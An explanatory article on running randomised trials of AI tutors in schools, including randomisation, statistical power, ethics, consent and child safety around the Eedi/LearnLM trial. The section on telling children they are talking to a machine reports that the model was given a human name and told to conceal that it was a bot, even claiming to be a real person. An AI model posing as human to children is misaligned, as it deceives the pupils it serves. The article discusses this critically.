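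Eedi has elements of both. The AI tutor is behind a log-in, but the teaching tips go to the teacher. If half of a class had Eedi, and an email told the teacher that many of them add the denominators when they add fractions, the teacher would probably explain fractions again to the whole class. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*, an earlier outline of the trial, describes Eedi as part of classroom teaching, so teachers would have to run two kinds of lesson in one room. Schools may also struggle to explain why only some pupils were chosen, according to Moratti's EEF guide, *How to choose the right level of randomisation in trials*.

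Randomising classes solves some of this, but a teacher may have two classes in the same year group, and colleagues share lesson plans. English schools also tend to sort pupils into maths classes by attainment. *Does the classroom level matter* points out that this makes classmates similar whether or not a trial's design allows for it. If the draw gives Eedi to the top set and withholds it from the third set, the comparison is nearly worthless. Where a school has similar classes, researchers can pair them and randomise within each pair. Randomising teachers makes sense when the programme is for teachers. In Arlington, Texas, researchers randomised 224 teachers to receive coaching on using Khan Academy either that year or the next.

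If a trial randomises year groups, all the Year 8 teachers in a school do the same thing, so they can plan together, and no pupil sits next to someone in the other trial group. Some contamination remains because most maths teachers in English secondary schools teach several year groups. A teacher with Eedi in Year 7 may use its tips with a control class in Year 9, which would make Eedi look less effective than it is. The team should at least record which teachers have classes in both trial groups.

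Randomising whole schools is the cleanest option and the simplest for teachers. But Moratti warns that some schools may drop out if they are assigned to the control group and none of their pupils get the product. In the Eedi trial, at least one year group in every school gets the product, which gives schools a reason to stay.

### How the draw worked

The crudest method is to toss a coin for each school. With 20 schools, this gives a split of 15 to 5 or worse about one time in 25, and even a 10 to 10 split can put the ten largest schools in the same group. Torgerson and Torgerson recommend restricting the randomisation in trials with fewer than about 100 units.

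In stratified randomisation, researchers sort the schools into strata, such as the ten largest and the ten smallest, and then draw five from each at random for the group that will use the product. This works well for one or two characteristics, but with more, there are soon too few schools in each stratum. Minimisation handles several characteristics better. Researchers assign the first school to a group at random, then put each later school in whichever group keeps the two most alike. Some researchers instead match schools in pairs and draw one from each pair for the group that will use the product, but this complicates the analysis if a school drops out, and it leaves one school unpaired if the number of schools is odd.

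The Eedi team used constrained randomisation, in which a computer generates many possible allocations, discards the unbalanced ones and picks one of the rest at random. The team did this in two stages because a school can't split three year groups equally.

In the first stage, the team divided the schools into two pools of 14. Schools in one pool would get Eedi in one year group, and schools in the other would get it in two. The team simulated 100,000 ways of forming the pools and scored each on how far the pools differed in school size and in the share of low-income pupils. They kept the most balanced 20% and chose one of those 20,000 at random. Without this step, most of the large schools might by chance have ended up in the pool with two Eedi year groups, and any advantage of large schools would have looked partly like an effect of Eedi.

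In the second stage, the team randomly chose one year group in each first-pool school to get Eedi. It then used the same counts for the year groups that would *not* get Eedi in the second pool. The table shows how this works with an invented split of 5, 5 and 4.

| Year | Eedi year groups in the first pool | Eedi year groups in the second pool | Total with Eedi | Total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
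| Year 7 | 5 | 14 − 5 = 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Year 8 | 5 | 14 − 5 = 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Year 9 | 4 | 14 − 4 = 10 | 14 | 14 |
| All | 14 | 28 | 42 | 42 |

Each year is always split 14 and 14 between the two groups. Because older pupils score higher, having more Year 9s in one group than the other would distort the comparison.

The team assigned schools to pools at random, except for one that it placed in the first pool because of a practical constraint at that school. Its year groups had a one in three chance of getting Eedi, against about one in two elsewhere. This does little harm, since the year groups that got Eedi within the school were still chosen at random, but the analysis has to allow for the unequal chances.

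Goel plans to do so with randomisation inference. Sims, Anders and colleagues explain in *Experimental education research* that the same schools would have given a different result if the draw had come out differently. So the computer repeats the whole procedure thousands of times, with the awkward school fixed in its pool each time, and calculates the gap between the groups that each draw would have shown if Eedi had no effect. If hardly any of these gaps are as large as the real one, luck in the draw is a poor explanation for it. This is also a reason to keep 20,000 acceptable draws rather than the best ten, which would give very few gaps to compare with the real one.

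The same reasoning shows why a trial needs more than a handful of clusters. With six schools, three in each group, there are only 20 possible draws. Even the most extreme result, counting both directions, would turn up by chance in 2 of the 20, or 10% of the time, so no result could pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With eight schools, four in each group, there are 70 possible draws, and the most extreme result would turn up in 2 of them, or about 3% of the time. Torgerson and Torgerson report four schools per group as the lowest minimum anyone suggests, while others say seven.

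### Keeping the allocation secret until the baseline test

The order of events matters as much as the method of drawing. Schools should agree to take part, and pupils should then sit the baseline test, before anyone makes the draw. Until the draw, nobody who recruits schools, teaches the pupils or works for the supplier should be able to predict its result. Researchers call this concealed allocation, and Torgerson and Torgerson stress that it is always possible. People sometimes confuse it with blinding, which means that pupils and teachers never find out which group they are in. Blinding isn't feasible when one group has an AI tutor on the screen.

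People who can predict or change the allocation can bias the trial. A researcher who tosses a coin in front of a disappointed head teacher may be tempted to toss it again. Even a seemingly random rule, such as assigning pupils by odd and even birthdays, lets a teacher work out in advance who will get the product and leave out a child who seems unlikely to benefit. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from medicine, where trials tend to report better results for the treatment when someone could have tampered with the allocation.

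The person who makes the draw should have no stake in the outcome. This excludes the supplier and, ideally, researchers who have spent years developing the idea. A statistician from another department could make the draw. Universities that run medical trials often have a web service that makes the draw and then locks the result.

Pupils sit the baseline test before the draw because teachers may prepare them differently once they know which group the pupils are in. Schools should also assign teachers to classes before the draw. A head of maths who knows that Year 8 is getting Eedi might give Year 8 the most enthusiastic teachers, and the trial would then measure the combined effect of Eedi and those teachers.

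Goel says that the team will tell teachers the allocation before the school year begins, but doesn't give a date for the baseline test or say who did the randomisation. If pupils sit the first Star Maths test in September, their teachers will already know who has Eedi. Scores from England's primary maths test could serve as a check, because all three year groups sat it before their teachers learned the allocation. A baseline can be a different test from the final one if it predicts the final scores well. Singh, Uwimpuhwe and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Power Calculations in Educational Trials*, found a correlation of about 0.66 between the primary test and maths results at 16.

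### Why 15,000 pupils count as about 800

Pupils in the same year group at the same school have the same teachers, timetable and neighbourhood, so their scores resemble one another. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), measures this resemblance as the share of the variance in scores that lies between clusters (here, year groups) rather than between pupils within them. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a test with a standard deviation of 20 points has a variance of 400. If ρ = 0.1, 40 of that 400 lies between year groups, so year-group averages have a standard deviation of √40, or about 6 points, before anyone gets a new product.

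These differences don't shrink when more pupils in the same year groups take the test. A 200th pupil from one Year 8 adds very little information about whether that Year 8 was going to have a good year anyway. The design effect puts a number on this. It is the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of pupils a trial needs:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of pupils per cluster. Goel uses 168, an average that gives small year groups more weight. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 167 × 0.1 = 17.7. At 168 pupils each, the 84 year groups contain 14,112 pupils, and 14,112 ÷ 17.7 is about 800. The trial is therefore about as informative as one that randomised 800 individual pupils, before allowing for the baseline test. With ρ = 0.2, the equivalent is about 410 pupils.

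Torgerson and Torgerson's rule of thumb is that randomising classes or schools takes four to eight times as many pupils as randomising individuals. This is about right for classes of 30, where the formula gives 3.9 times with ρ = 0.1 and 6.8 times with ρ = 0.2, but much too low for whole year groups.

Researchers have to guess ρ before a trial, usually from older test results. Singh and colleagues calculated ρ from England's national pupil records. For maths, the share of variation between schools was typically 0.03 at age 7, 0.11 at age 11 and 0.10 at age 16. Goel's range of 0.1 to 0.2 for pupils aged 11 to 14 starts near the figures for ages 11 and 16 and allows for a higher ρ.

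### The smallest effect the trial can detect

The minimum detectable effect, or MDES (the S is for "size"), is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance of detecting, usually 80%. Dong and Maynard (2013), in *PowerUp!*, give formulas for 21 kinds of study along with a spreadsheet that does the sums, and Goel used an online calculator based on it. For a trial that randomises clusters of pupils, the formula is:

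MDES = M × √{ [ρ(1 − R₂²) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R₁²)/n] ÷ [P(1 − P)J] }

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the Eedi trial |
|---|---|---|
| J | number of clusters | 84 year groups |
| n | pupils per cluster | 168 |
| ρ | intraclass correlation | 0.1 |
| R₂² | share of the variation *between* clusters that baseline scores and other background data explain | 0.3 |
| R₁² | the same for variation between pupils *within* a cluster | 0.6 |
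| P | share of clusters that get the product | ½ |
| M | multiplier for the chosen threshold and chance of success | about 2.83 |

The square root is the standard error, which is how far the trial's estimate will typically fall from the true effect through luck alone. M is the sum of two numbers. The first is about 1.99, the number of standard errors an estimate has to be from zero to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true effect were exactly that big, luck would leave half of all trials short of significance. The second number, 0.85, is how many standard errors larger the true effect has to be for 80% of trials to reach significance.

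In the Eedi trial, the first term is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and the second is 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ 168 = 0.002. Dividing their sum, 0.072, by ¼ × 84 = 21 gives 0.0034. The square root is 0.059, and multiplying that by 2.83 gives 0.166 SD, the lower of the two figures in the registry. The higher figure, 0.242 SD, assumes that ρ is 0.2 and that two schools drop out, which leaves 78 year groups.

Nearly all of the 0.072 comes from differences between year groups, so some design changes make a big difference and others hardly any. The next table starts from the 0.166 case and changes one thing at a time.

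| Change to the design | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0.166 SD |
| Test a random 25 pupils in each year group instead of all of them | 0.18 SD |
| Do without baseline scores | 0.20 SD |
| Find a baseline that explains 62% of the variation between year groups | 0.12 SD |
| Randomise the 28 schools instead of the 84 year groups | 0.29 SD |
| Recruit about 230 year groups (77 schools) | 0.10 SD |
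| Randomise the same pupils individually | 0.03 SD |

Testing 2,100 pupils instead of 14,112 would reduce precision very little, and researchers could use the savings to recruit more schools. Because testing fewer pupils matters so little, the trial can also estimate the effect on low-income pupils almost as precisely as the effect on all pupils. If each year group has 40 low-income pupils, and the other assumptions hold for them too, the smallest detectable effect for them is 0.17 SD.

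Without baseline scores, the team would need about 123 year groups, or 13 more schools, to bring the smallest detectable effect back to 0.166. The 62% in the table is roughly what Singh and colleagues found for the differences between schools in English at 16, so Goel's 30% may be cautious. An equal split between the groups is normally best, though not by much. If only a third of the year groups could have Eedi, perhaps because there were too few human tutors, the smallest detectable effect would rise by only 6%.

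The formula treats the 84 year groups as unrelated, but each school supplies three of them. Comparing year groups within the same school removes differences between schools, so the trial can detect smaller effects. If differences between schools account for 0.04 of the 0.07 unexplained variation between year groups, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.12 SD. The estimate of 0.166 SD may therefore be too high, although 0.242 SD is still possible if year groups differ more than expected.

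### Is that sensitive enough?

The Eedi trial has a minimum detectable effect of 0.166 SD, so it would probably detect an effect near the top of the usual range for maths practice software (0.05 to 0.20 SD). If the true effect is 0.10 SD, the trial has only about a 40% chance of a significant result, so a finding of "no significant difference" in 2027 would be weak evidence that Eedi doesn't work. To detect an effect of 0.10 SD reliably, it would need nearly three times as many schools. Few trials come close to that size; the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, for instance, had 53 clusters.

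Randomising whole schools would be harder still. Singh and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect of 0.10 SD in maths at 16 takes more than 230 schools with at least 30 pupils each. The Open Innovation Team's 50 to 70 schools in each group could detect an effect of about 0.14 SD on the Eedi trial's assumptions. Two trials in England show how randomising schools raises the number needed. Staunton and Welbourne's tutoring trial randomised pupils and planned for 62 schools and 5,208 pupils. The trial in Morton and Smith's *Effectiveness Trial of Mathematical Reasoning Statistical Analysis Plan* randomised schools and has 240 schools and 6,168 pupils.

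Randomising pupils takes far fewer of them than randomising year groups, even with heavy contamination. About 1,250 individually randomised pupils with good baseline scores are enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD, compared with about 38,600 pupils in 230 year groups. If half of the control pupils got the full benefit of the product, the measured effect would drop to 0.05 SD and the trial would need about 5,000 pupils. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, which simulated the problem for health education, found that individually randomised trials were usually more powerful despite contamination, and that cluster trials could be just as biased.

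However, the trial would then measure an effect of 0.05 for a product whose real effect is 0.10. Researchers can correct for this if they know which control pupils got the product, but they can't easily measure how much an email changed a teacher's explanation of fractions. For an AI tutor that pupils use on their own accounts at home, randomising pupils is probably the best choice. Eedi works partly through teachers and in lessons, so randomising year groups seems a sensible compromise.

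Low precision is normal in this field. In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019) found an average effect of 0.06 SD across 141 large trials from the EEF and its American counterpart. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, averaged 0.30 SD in width. Sims and colleagues found a median width of 0.24 SD for the same two funders and no appreciable improvement in EEF trials published up to 2025. The Eedi trial's interval should be about 0.23 SD wide if the favourable assumptions hold.

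Sims and colleagues conclude that trials are often the wrong tool for helping schools choose between programmes that are already in wide use. They would rather use national test records to compare schools that adopted a programme with similar schools that did not. When researchers checked such comparisons against trials, the typical bias was 0.01 to 0.03 SD, smaller than the random error of 0.06 in the Eedi trial. This is a strong argument for using such comparisons to evaluate established software, but a weaker one for a new AI tutor that few schools use. The figures also cover only the bias from *schools* choosing a programme. Where pupils themselves decide how much to use it, as in the 5 percent problem, Sims and colleagues accept that bias is considerably harder to remove without randomisation.

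### Why small trials overstate what they find

A trial that is too small will often miss a real effect, and when it does find a statistically significant effect, the estimate is usually too big.

The Eedi trial can show why. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 SD. With a standard error of 0.059, an estimate must reach about 0.12 to be significant, so every significant positive result would be an overestimate, averaging about 0.16. In the less favourable case, with ρ = 0.2 and two schools lost, the threshold is 0.17 and the average significant positive result is about 0.22, more than double the true effect. All estimates together would average 0.10, but the significance threshold removes those that are low or accurate.

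Significant results from smaller trials exaggerate the true effect more and are more likely to point in the wrong direction. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) gives the example of a true effect of 0.20 SD in a study with a 13% chance of detecting it, roughly the power of a trial of 65 pupils without baseline scores. In such a study, only estimates above 0.49 SD or below −0.49 SD are significant, and the negative ones would suggest that the product does harm. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) calculates that, at this level of power, significant results are on average 2.9 times too large, so the typical published "success" would be about 0.58 SD. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation in which, at 6% power, significant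 results are 9.7 times too large and one in four points in the wrong direction.

In a study of only 58 pupils, an estimated effect has to be large to be statistically significant, whether or not the true effect is large. People tend to take a significant result from so small a group as a sign that the true effect is strong, but the result would come with a large estimate either way.

The error then carries over into the next trial. *A Practical Guide* gives a medical example in which an early study suggests that a drug cuts a risk by about 35%, when the truth is nearer 8%. The researchers plan a follow-up with 500 patients, far too few to detect the real effect, and when they find nothing they conclude that the first result failed to replicate. The same problem arises in schools, because the number of pupils a trial needs rises with the square of the precision required. A team that expects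 an effect of 0.30 SD from an AI tutor, because an early trial found one, would recruit about 140 pupils. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, the team needs nine times as many, and 140 pupils give it about a 15% chance of detecting the effect. Gelman (2023), in *A chain as strong as its strongest link*, calls this a feedback loop of poor studies, in which unrealistic optimism keeps leading to disappointment. He adds that non-randomised studies have the same problem whenever people select results for being large or significant.

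*Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022), by several of the same researchers as *Experimental education research*, estimated how much this matters in practice. The EEF normally runs a first trial under good conditions and repeats it on a larger scale if the result is promising. Across 22 promising trials, the estimated effects were too large by an average of 52% or more. A programme may therefore do worse in its second trial because the first overestimated its effect, not only because schools used it poorly.

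The best protection against exaggerated results is a trial large enough to detect the effect researchers realistically expect, which for most software is 0.10 SD or less rather than the figure from a company's pilot. If they can't run a trial that large, they can publish the result whatever it is, with its confidence interval, and estimate how much a significant finding from a trial of that size would tend to exaggerate the effect. If the Eedi trial reports 0.17 SD in 2027, that would be good news, but it would probably be wise for a head teacher to plan for an effect nearer 0.10 SD.

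## When it is acceptable to withhold an AI tool from children

A trial deliberately keeps a product away from some children. If an AI tutor might help them, it can seem wrong to give it to only half of a year group for the sake of research. Sanders and Hirneis write in *We need a balanced approach to research ethics* that the people who object are often the ones who design or deliver the programmes. That is understandable, as they are also the most convinced that the programmes work. Control pupils can also complain that they sit the same extra tests as everyone else and may get nothing for it.

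### Does anybody know that the tool helps?

The standard answer in medicine is that a trial is acceptable while there is equipoise, meaning that informed people honestly disagree about which treatment is better. *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* (Binik, Weijer and colleagues) extends the idea to trials that randomise whole clinics, schools or communities. The disagreement must be among experts as a group, so a researcher who is privately sure that a product works can still run an ethical trial of it. An ethics committee should also ask whether experts would still disagree if they all knew what earlier studies had found.

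Withholding most AI tools from a control group is acceptable at the moment, because the children who go without may learn as much as those who get the tool, or more. In Kraft's collection of school trials, 36% of the effects were close to zero or negative, and in a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted access to GPT-4 harmed pupils' exam results.

Equipoise depends on what the trial compares and measures. Most teachers would expect pupils with a chatbot to finish more of their homework, so a trial that measured only homework completion would be hard to justify. They disagree much more about how well those pupils would do on a test without the chatbot.

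Deciding who counts as an expert is harder in education than in medicine. *Research ethics in 'Closing the Gap'* (Fancourt, 2017) discusses this problem in a project in England that included seven trials randomising whole schools. Many organisations took part, including the schools, so it was not obvious whose disagreement counted. One practical test would be to ask a dozen teachers and researchers with no stake in the product to predict the result. If they all expect a large gain, the trial needs some other justification.

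Binik and colleagues argue that equipoise lasts until the evidence convinces the experts as a group, which usually happens only when the trial ends. They are replying to a long-standing objection that researchers usually run a trial because a pilot went well, and a good pilot is already a reason to think the product works. Their reply seems even stronger in education, where promising first trials overstated the effect by an average of 52% or more.

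Some ethicists reject equipoise because they see it as part of a doctor's duty to a patient, which researchers do not share. Binik and colleagues base it instead on the state's duty to protect citizens who volunteer for research. The state's duty to children in school is probably stronger, because the law requires them to be educated.

### When there are not enough places

Sometimes experts agree that something helps, but there is not enough of it for everyone. If a school has 30 places with a human tutor and 90 pupils who would benefit equally, drawing lots gives each pupil a one in three chance of a place. This is fair even without equipoise, and the 60 pupils who miss out form a control group.

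Toroyan, Roberts and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Hackney, a poor part of London, which they describe in *Effectiveness of out-of-home day care for disadvantaged families*. Far more families applied to a new day-care centre than it could take, and the local education department agreed to draw lots. The draw covered every place except those the centre kept for emergencies and for children referred by social services. It included families who refused to join the study, so parents could not improve their chances by agreeing to take part.

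An earlier review of eight randomised trials had found that day care improves children's development, so there was arguably no equipoise on this question. But after 18 months, the children with a place scored only slightly higher on a developmental test, and the difference could easily be chance. They were also more likely to have fluid in the middle ear, which can affect hearing (46%, against 26% of control children). With only 143 children the estimates are imprecise, but missing out on a place was less clearly a loss than most applicants would have assumed.

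Scarcity is often not a valid reason to give software to only some children, because another login costs almost nothing. A company that could easily supply every class cannot justify withholding its product by creating a shortage for a trial. Real shortages arise when a product depends on human tutors, as Eedi's does, or when a school has only one set of laptops.

A lottery is also fair only between pupils with similar claims to a place. Suppose ten of the 90 pupils are two years behind. The school could give them places first and draw lots for the other 20 places among the remaining 80 pupils. The researchers would then have to leave those ten out of the comparison, because the control group would contain nobody like them.

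### Schools withhold things without a trial

*Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* argues that organisations keep new programmes from people all the time. A pilot in 25 schools excludes every other school, and a gradual roll-out makes some pupils wait for years. England's AI tutoring programme also leaves some children out at first, because only some schools test it before the national launch. If the government chose those schools at random, it would not leave any more children without a tutor, and it would learn much more about whether the tutors help.

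This justifies a trial only if the children would have gone without anyway. Suppose a head teacher was going to buy an AI tutor for all of Year 8 in September, and a trial leaves half of them without it until July. Those pupils go without because of the trial, so the team has to rely on equipoise. Promising them the product later is not enough to justify withholding it. As Binik and colleagues point out, if it is wrong to deny children something, it is not clear why denying it for a year is acceptable.

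### Why people dislike experiments

In 2018 the press reported that the education company Pearson had randomly given students at different schools one of three versions of its maths and computer science software. Two versions showed encouraging messages and the third showed none. Many people condemned the experiment, though apparently nobody had objected when the software gave no encouragement to anyone. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems.

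*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a decision to give everyone policy A, give everyone policy B, or run an experiment comparing the two. In a scenario about teachers' well-being, 12% objected to one policy, 28% to the other and 32% to the experiment.

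*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) gives a simpler explanation, which is that people object to an experiment when they object to one of the options in it. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% are allergic to peanuts, 60% will object to an experiment that randomly gives people one or the other, even if none of them objects to experiments in general. The figures for teachers fit this explanation, since 12% objected to one option and 28% to the other, a total of 40%, which is more than the 32% who objected to the experiment.

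Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment comparing them, in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than people's own less preferred policy. Across all five, 24% of people objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment as the best option. Another team reproduced the finding in a direct repeat but not in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) defend the finding against that team in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*.

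So some people probably do dislike experiments as such, but these scenarios are weak evidence about withholding, because both groups got something. Participants' written comments are more useful. In four of the studies by Meyer and colleagues, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% complained about this when a policy applied to everyone, although nobody had asked those people either. This is inconsistent, but a trial team can respond by telling parents about the trial early and saying plainly that nobody yet knows whether the product works.

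### What a trial must not take away

Uncertainty about whether an AI tool helps, or a limited supply of it, can justify not giving pupils something new, but neither is a good reason to remove support they already have. In the 2025 trial that Google and Eedi ran with 165 pupils, the control group kept the pre-written hints the platform already gave everyone, and pupils in both groups could still ask for a human tutor at any time. Keeping this support was worthwhile, even though it probably made the groups a little more alike.

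An AI feature that is optional for one child can be essential for a disabled child. A dyslexic pupil, for example, may depend on software that reads worksheets aloud. A trial that bans AI in control classes must exempt such software, and in England failing to do so could breach equality law.

Binik and colleagues describe a rule for doctors that would work well in trials of educational AI. Even when a trial as a whole is ethical, a doctor should not enrol a patient for whom taking part would be medically irresponsible. Similarly, the teacher in charge of special needs should be able to keep a child out of a trial. The teacher should decide this before children are randomly assigned to groups, when nobody knows which group the child would be in.

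Schools should not withhold support that is known to work either. Human tutoring raises attainment by about 0.3 SD on average, so a trial that cancels tutoring to create a control group is very hard to defend. Replacing a human tutor with an AI tutor needs strong evidence that the two are about equally good. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports tutors' concern that the government's AI tutoring tools will lack human oversight. A trial that adds the AI tutor to existing tutoring avoids withdrawing human support, though it tests the benefit of adding an AI tutor rather than the effect of replacing a human one.

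### When to stop early

Some researchers think that a trial should stop as soon as the product looks either harmful or beneficial. Binik and colleagues agree about serious harm but not about benefit, because early trends often disappear. If a team tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points during the year, using the usual 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference even if the product has no effect. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate effects, because the team stops when the estimate happens to be high.

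Waiting until July for a maths program is also much less serious than waiting for a drug that might save your life. It therefore seems right to finish a school trial that is going well, and to require less evidence to stop one that is going badly. The team should write the stopping rules in advance and leave the decision to people who do not work for the supplier. A single dangerous reply to a child should be enough to suspend the product, without a statistical test, while someone finds out what happened. The team could also agree to stop if a mid-year test shows that children using the product are clearly behind the control group.

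### Protecting the pupils who get the tool

Pupils who get the product face more of the risk than those in the control group, who are the focus of much of the debate about fairness. England's main guidance is the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated in January 2026. Under these standards, products for pupils should block harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and with common misspellings. They should also record what pupils type and what the software replies, and send high-risk alerts to the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

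A trial team also has to decide who acts on an alert, especially when pupils use the product at home in the evening. If researchers download the conversations only in July, a child who writes in November about being hurt at home will wait eight months for someone to notice.

The department also expects products not to give full solutions by default, and to show one only after a pupil has made a genuine attempt. This may be awkward for trials such as the EEF's planned science trial, in which one group will use Copilot or Gemini in standard mode and can get answers directly. There is a good case for testing this, since many pupils already use chatbots that way, but the team should be ready to explain to schools why it is departing from the standards.

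The strongest protection is for a person to read every message before a child does. In the 2025 Eedi trial, 17 experienced tutors checked messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. They sent 74% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports no harmful content and five factual errors (0.1% of drafts).

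The true error rate may be higher, because the reviewers checked only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed and would have missed any errors in messages that tutors approved as written.

Even if the reviewers missed nothing, finding no harmful drafts among 3,617 is statistically compatible with a rate of about one in every 1,200. At that rate, if 450,000 pupils each received 100 messages a year, 37,500 of those messages would be harmful. The real rate may be far lower, but a trial of this size cannot show that, so there is good reason to keep monitoring after the trial ends.

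Human review changes the teaching too. Pacing was the reason for 44% of tutors' edits, often because the model kept asking questions after a child had understood and wanted to move on. The trial is therefore evidence about LearnLM with a tutor in charge. An unsupervised version might frustrate pupils more, even if every message were accurate.

### Telling children that they are talking to a machine

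When pupils agreed to take part in the Eedi trial, the team told them that their tutors might use AI. After that, the screen looked the same whether a tutor was writing alone or checking LearnLM's drafts. The model was given a human name and instructed not to let pupils know that it was a bot. Its instructions included a sample reply to rude pupils, reminding them that they were speaking to a real person.

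There is a reasonable defence of hiding the difference. A qualified teacher read every message and took responsibility for it. Doing so also protected the comparison, because pupils who disliked AI could not cancel only the AI sessions. Google DeepMind's own research ethics committee gave the plan a favourable opinion.

The team could have told pupils more without spoiling the trial. The screen could have said that a tutor checks every message and that AI writes some of the drafts, and the team could have told pupils afterwards which sessions had used AI. Review by a committee outside the company would also have been more reassuring. If no tutor had been checking the messages, the same instructions would simply have deceived children.

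The standards now discourage hiding from pupils that they are talking to software. Under these standards, suppliers should avoid human names and characters, and phrases such as "I think", except in short, clearly marked role-play. Secrecy also makes a result less useful to schools, which need to know how well the product works with pupils who know what it is. Those pupils may try less hard or ask more embarrassing questions.

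### Data and age rules

In England, the Department for Education expects suppliers to assess privacy risks and explain what data they collect, in language children understand. Suppliers should not use pupils' personal data to train models without a legal basis. Training on pupils' work, such as essays, requires a parent's permission if the pupil is under 18, so a parent's failure to opt out of a trial does not count as permission. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, has a code for children's online services, under which children should know if someone is monitoring them.

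In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission has allowed schools to give this consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act limits when schools can share pupils' records with researchers. Trial teams also need to check a chatbot's terms of use for a minimum age that may exclude the youngest pupils.

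The English rules are still changing. In November 2026 the Department for Education published safety proposals that cover AI tutoring tools (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). A week later the minister Paul Waugh said that AI chatbots should not be used in schools (Tes, *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister*, 2026). It is unclear how his statement fits with the EEF's 2027 trials, two of which involve Gemini or Copilot.

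### Whose consent counts

The British Educational Research Association's ethical guidelines treat voluntary, informed consent as the normal starting point. Researchers can ask parents to opt in by returning a form, or inform parents and include every child whose parents do not opt out. Sanders and Hirneis defend the opt-out approach because parents who return forms are less likely to have low incomes or belong to ethnic minorities, so an opt-in trial can be too small and unrepresentative.

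An invented example shows how much this could matter. A trial has 1,000 eligible pupils, 300 of them disadvantaged. The product raises the scores of the other 700 by 0.10 SD but lowers those of disadvantaged pupils by 0.05 SD, so the true average effect is 0.055 SD. If 60% of the better-off parents return the consent form and only 30% of the disadvantaged parents do, the average effect among pupils in the trial is 0.074 SD, about a third too high. The trial also includes only 90 disadvantaged pupils, too few to show that the product harms them.

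The argument about size is weaker than the one about skew, at least when a trial randomises whole year groups. Testing fewer pupils in each year group reduces such a trial's precision only slightly, so losing a random half of the pupils would matter little.

The argument against opt-out consent is that parents who do not reply have not necessarily agreed. They may never have seen the letter, or may not read English well. Families who are enrolled only because of opt-out are probably the least likely to have understood what they were agreeing to, which should concern researchers. Opt-out is easier to defend if the school sends several reminders in the languages families speak, and if parents can refuse with one text message.

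Ethics committees sometimes accept opt-out consent. In the trial in *Enhancing children's numeracy and executive functions via their explicit integration*, which involved 193 children aged about three and four, a University of Oxford committee allowed this as an exception because it was more likely to include disadvantaged families. Parents who objected told the nursery, so the researchers did not learn who had refused.

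US federal regulations exempt studies of normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings, such as comparisons of teaching methods, from their consent requirements if the studies are unlikely to harm pupils' chances of learning required material. Privacy laws still apply. It is debatable whether a new AI tutor is a normal practice, and it is safer for a university's review board to decide than for the researchers.

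When a trial randomises whole schools, parents cannot choose which group their child is in. Sanders and Hirneis note that parents in such trials usually consent only to the collection and use of data, while the school decides what to teach, as it always does. That works well for a new textbook, but an AI tutor records what a child types and gives replies that nobody at the school has checked in advance. It therefore seems right to let parents refuse the tool as well as the research. The table shows one way to divide the decisions.

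| Decision | Who agrees | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the trial and accepting the draw | Head teacher, after consulting teachers | The school stays out |
| A child using the tool | Parent can opt out, and the child can say no | The child does the same work without the tool |
| Researchers using a child's test scores | Parent, by opt-in or opt-out | Researchers never receive the scores |
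| A company training its models on a child's work | Parent, by explicit permission | The company does not use the work |

A child whose parents refuse the tool but allow the tests should stay in the analysis, in the group the draw assigned. The school should collect refusals before the draw. If parents reply after learning their child's group, control-group parents may refuse the tests out of disappointment, and parents in the AI group may refuse because they distrust AI. The two groups would then no longer be alike.

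## Waitlist, stepped, interleaved and crossover designs

In a parallel trial, the simplest design, one group of schools gets the product and another doesn't. Head teachers often dislike this design because their school has an even chance of taking extra tests without getting the software. Other designs give every school the product at some point, or in some classes. Schools are happier to join these trials, but researchers usually learn less about long-term effects or need more tests, pupils or assumptions.

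### Waitlists

A waitlist trial is a parallel trial in which the control group gets the product after the final test. The analysis is the same as for any other parallel trial. Providing software to the control group later costs very little, and the promise of it gives control schools a reason to stay until their pupils have sat the last test.

The Education Endowment Foundation is using a waitlist in its 2027 trial of guidance on Microsoft Copilot for teachers in English colleges. Each college enters at least five subject departments, such as engineering, childcare or resit maths. Some of these departments, chosen at random, get a short digital guide to planning lessons with Copilot at the start of February. The others get it after the trial ends on 1 June.

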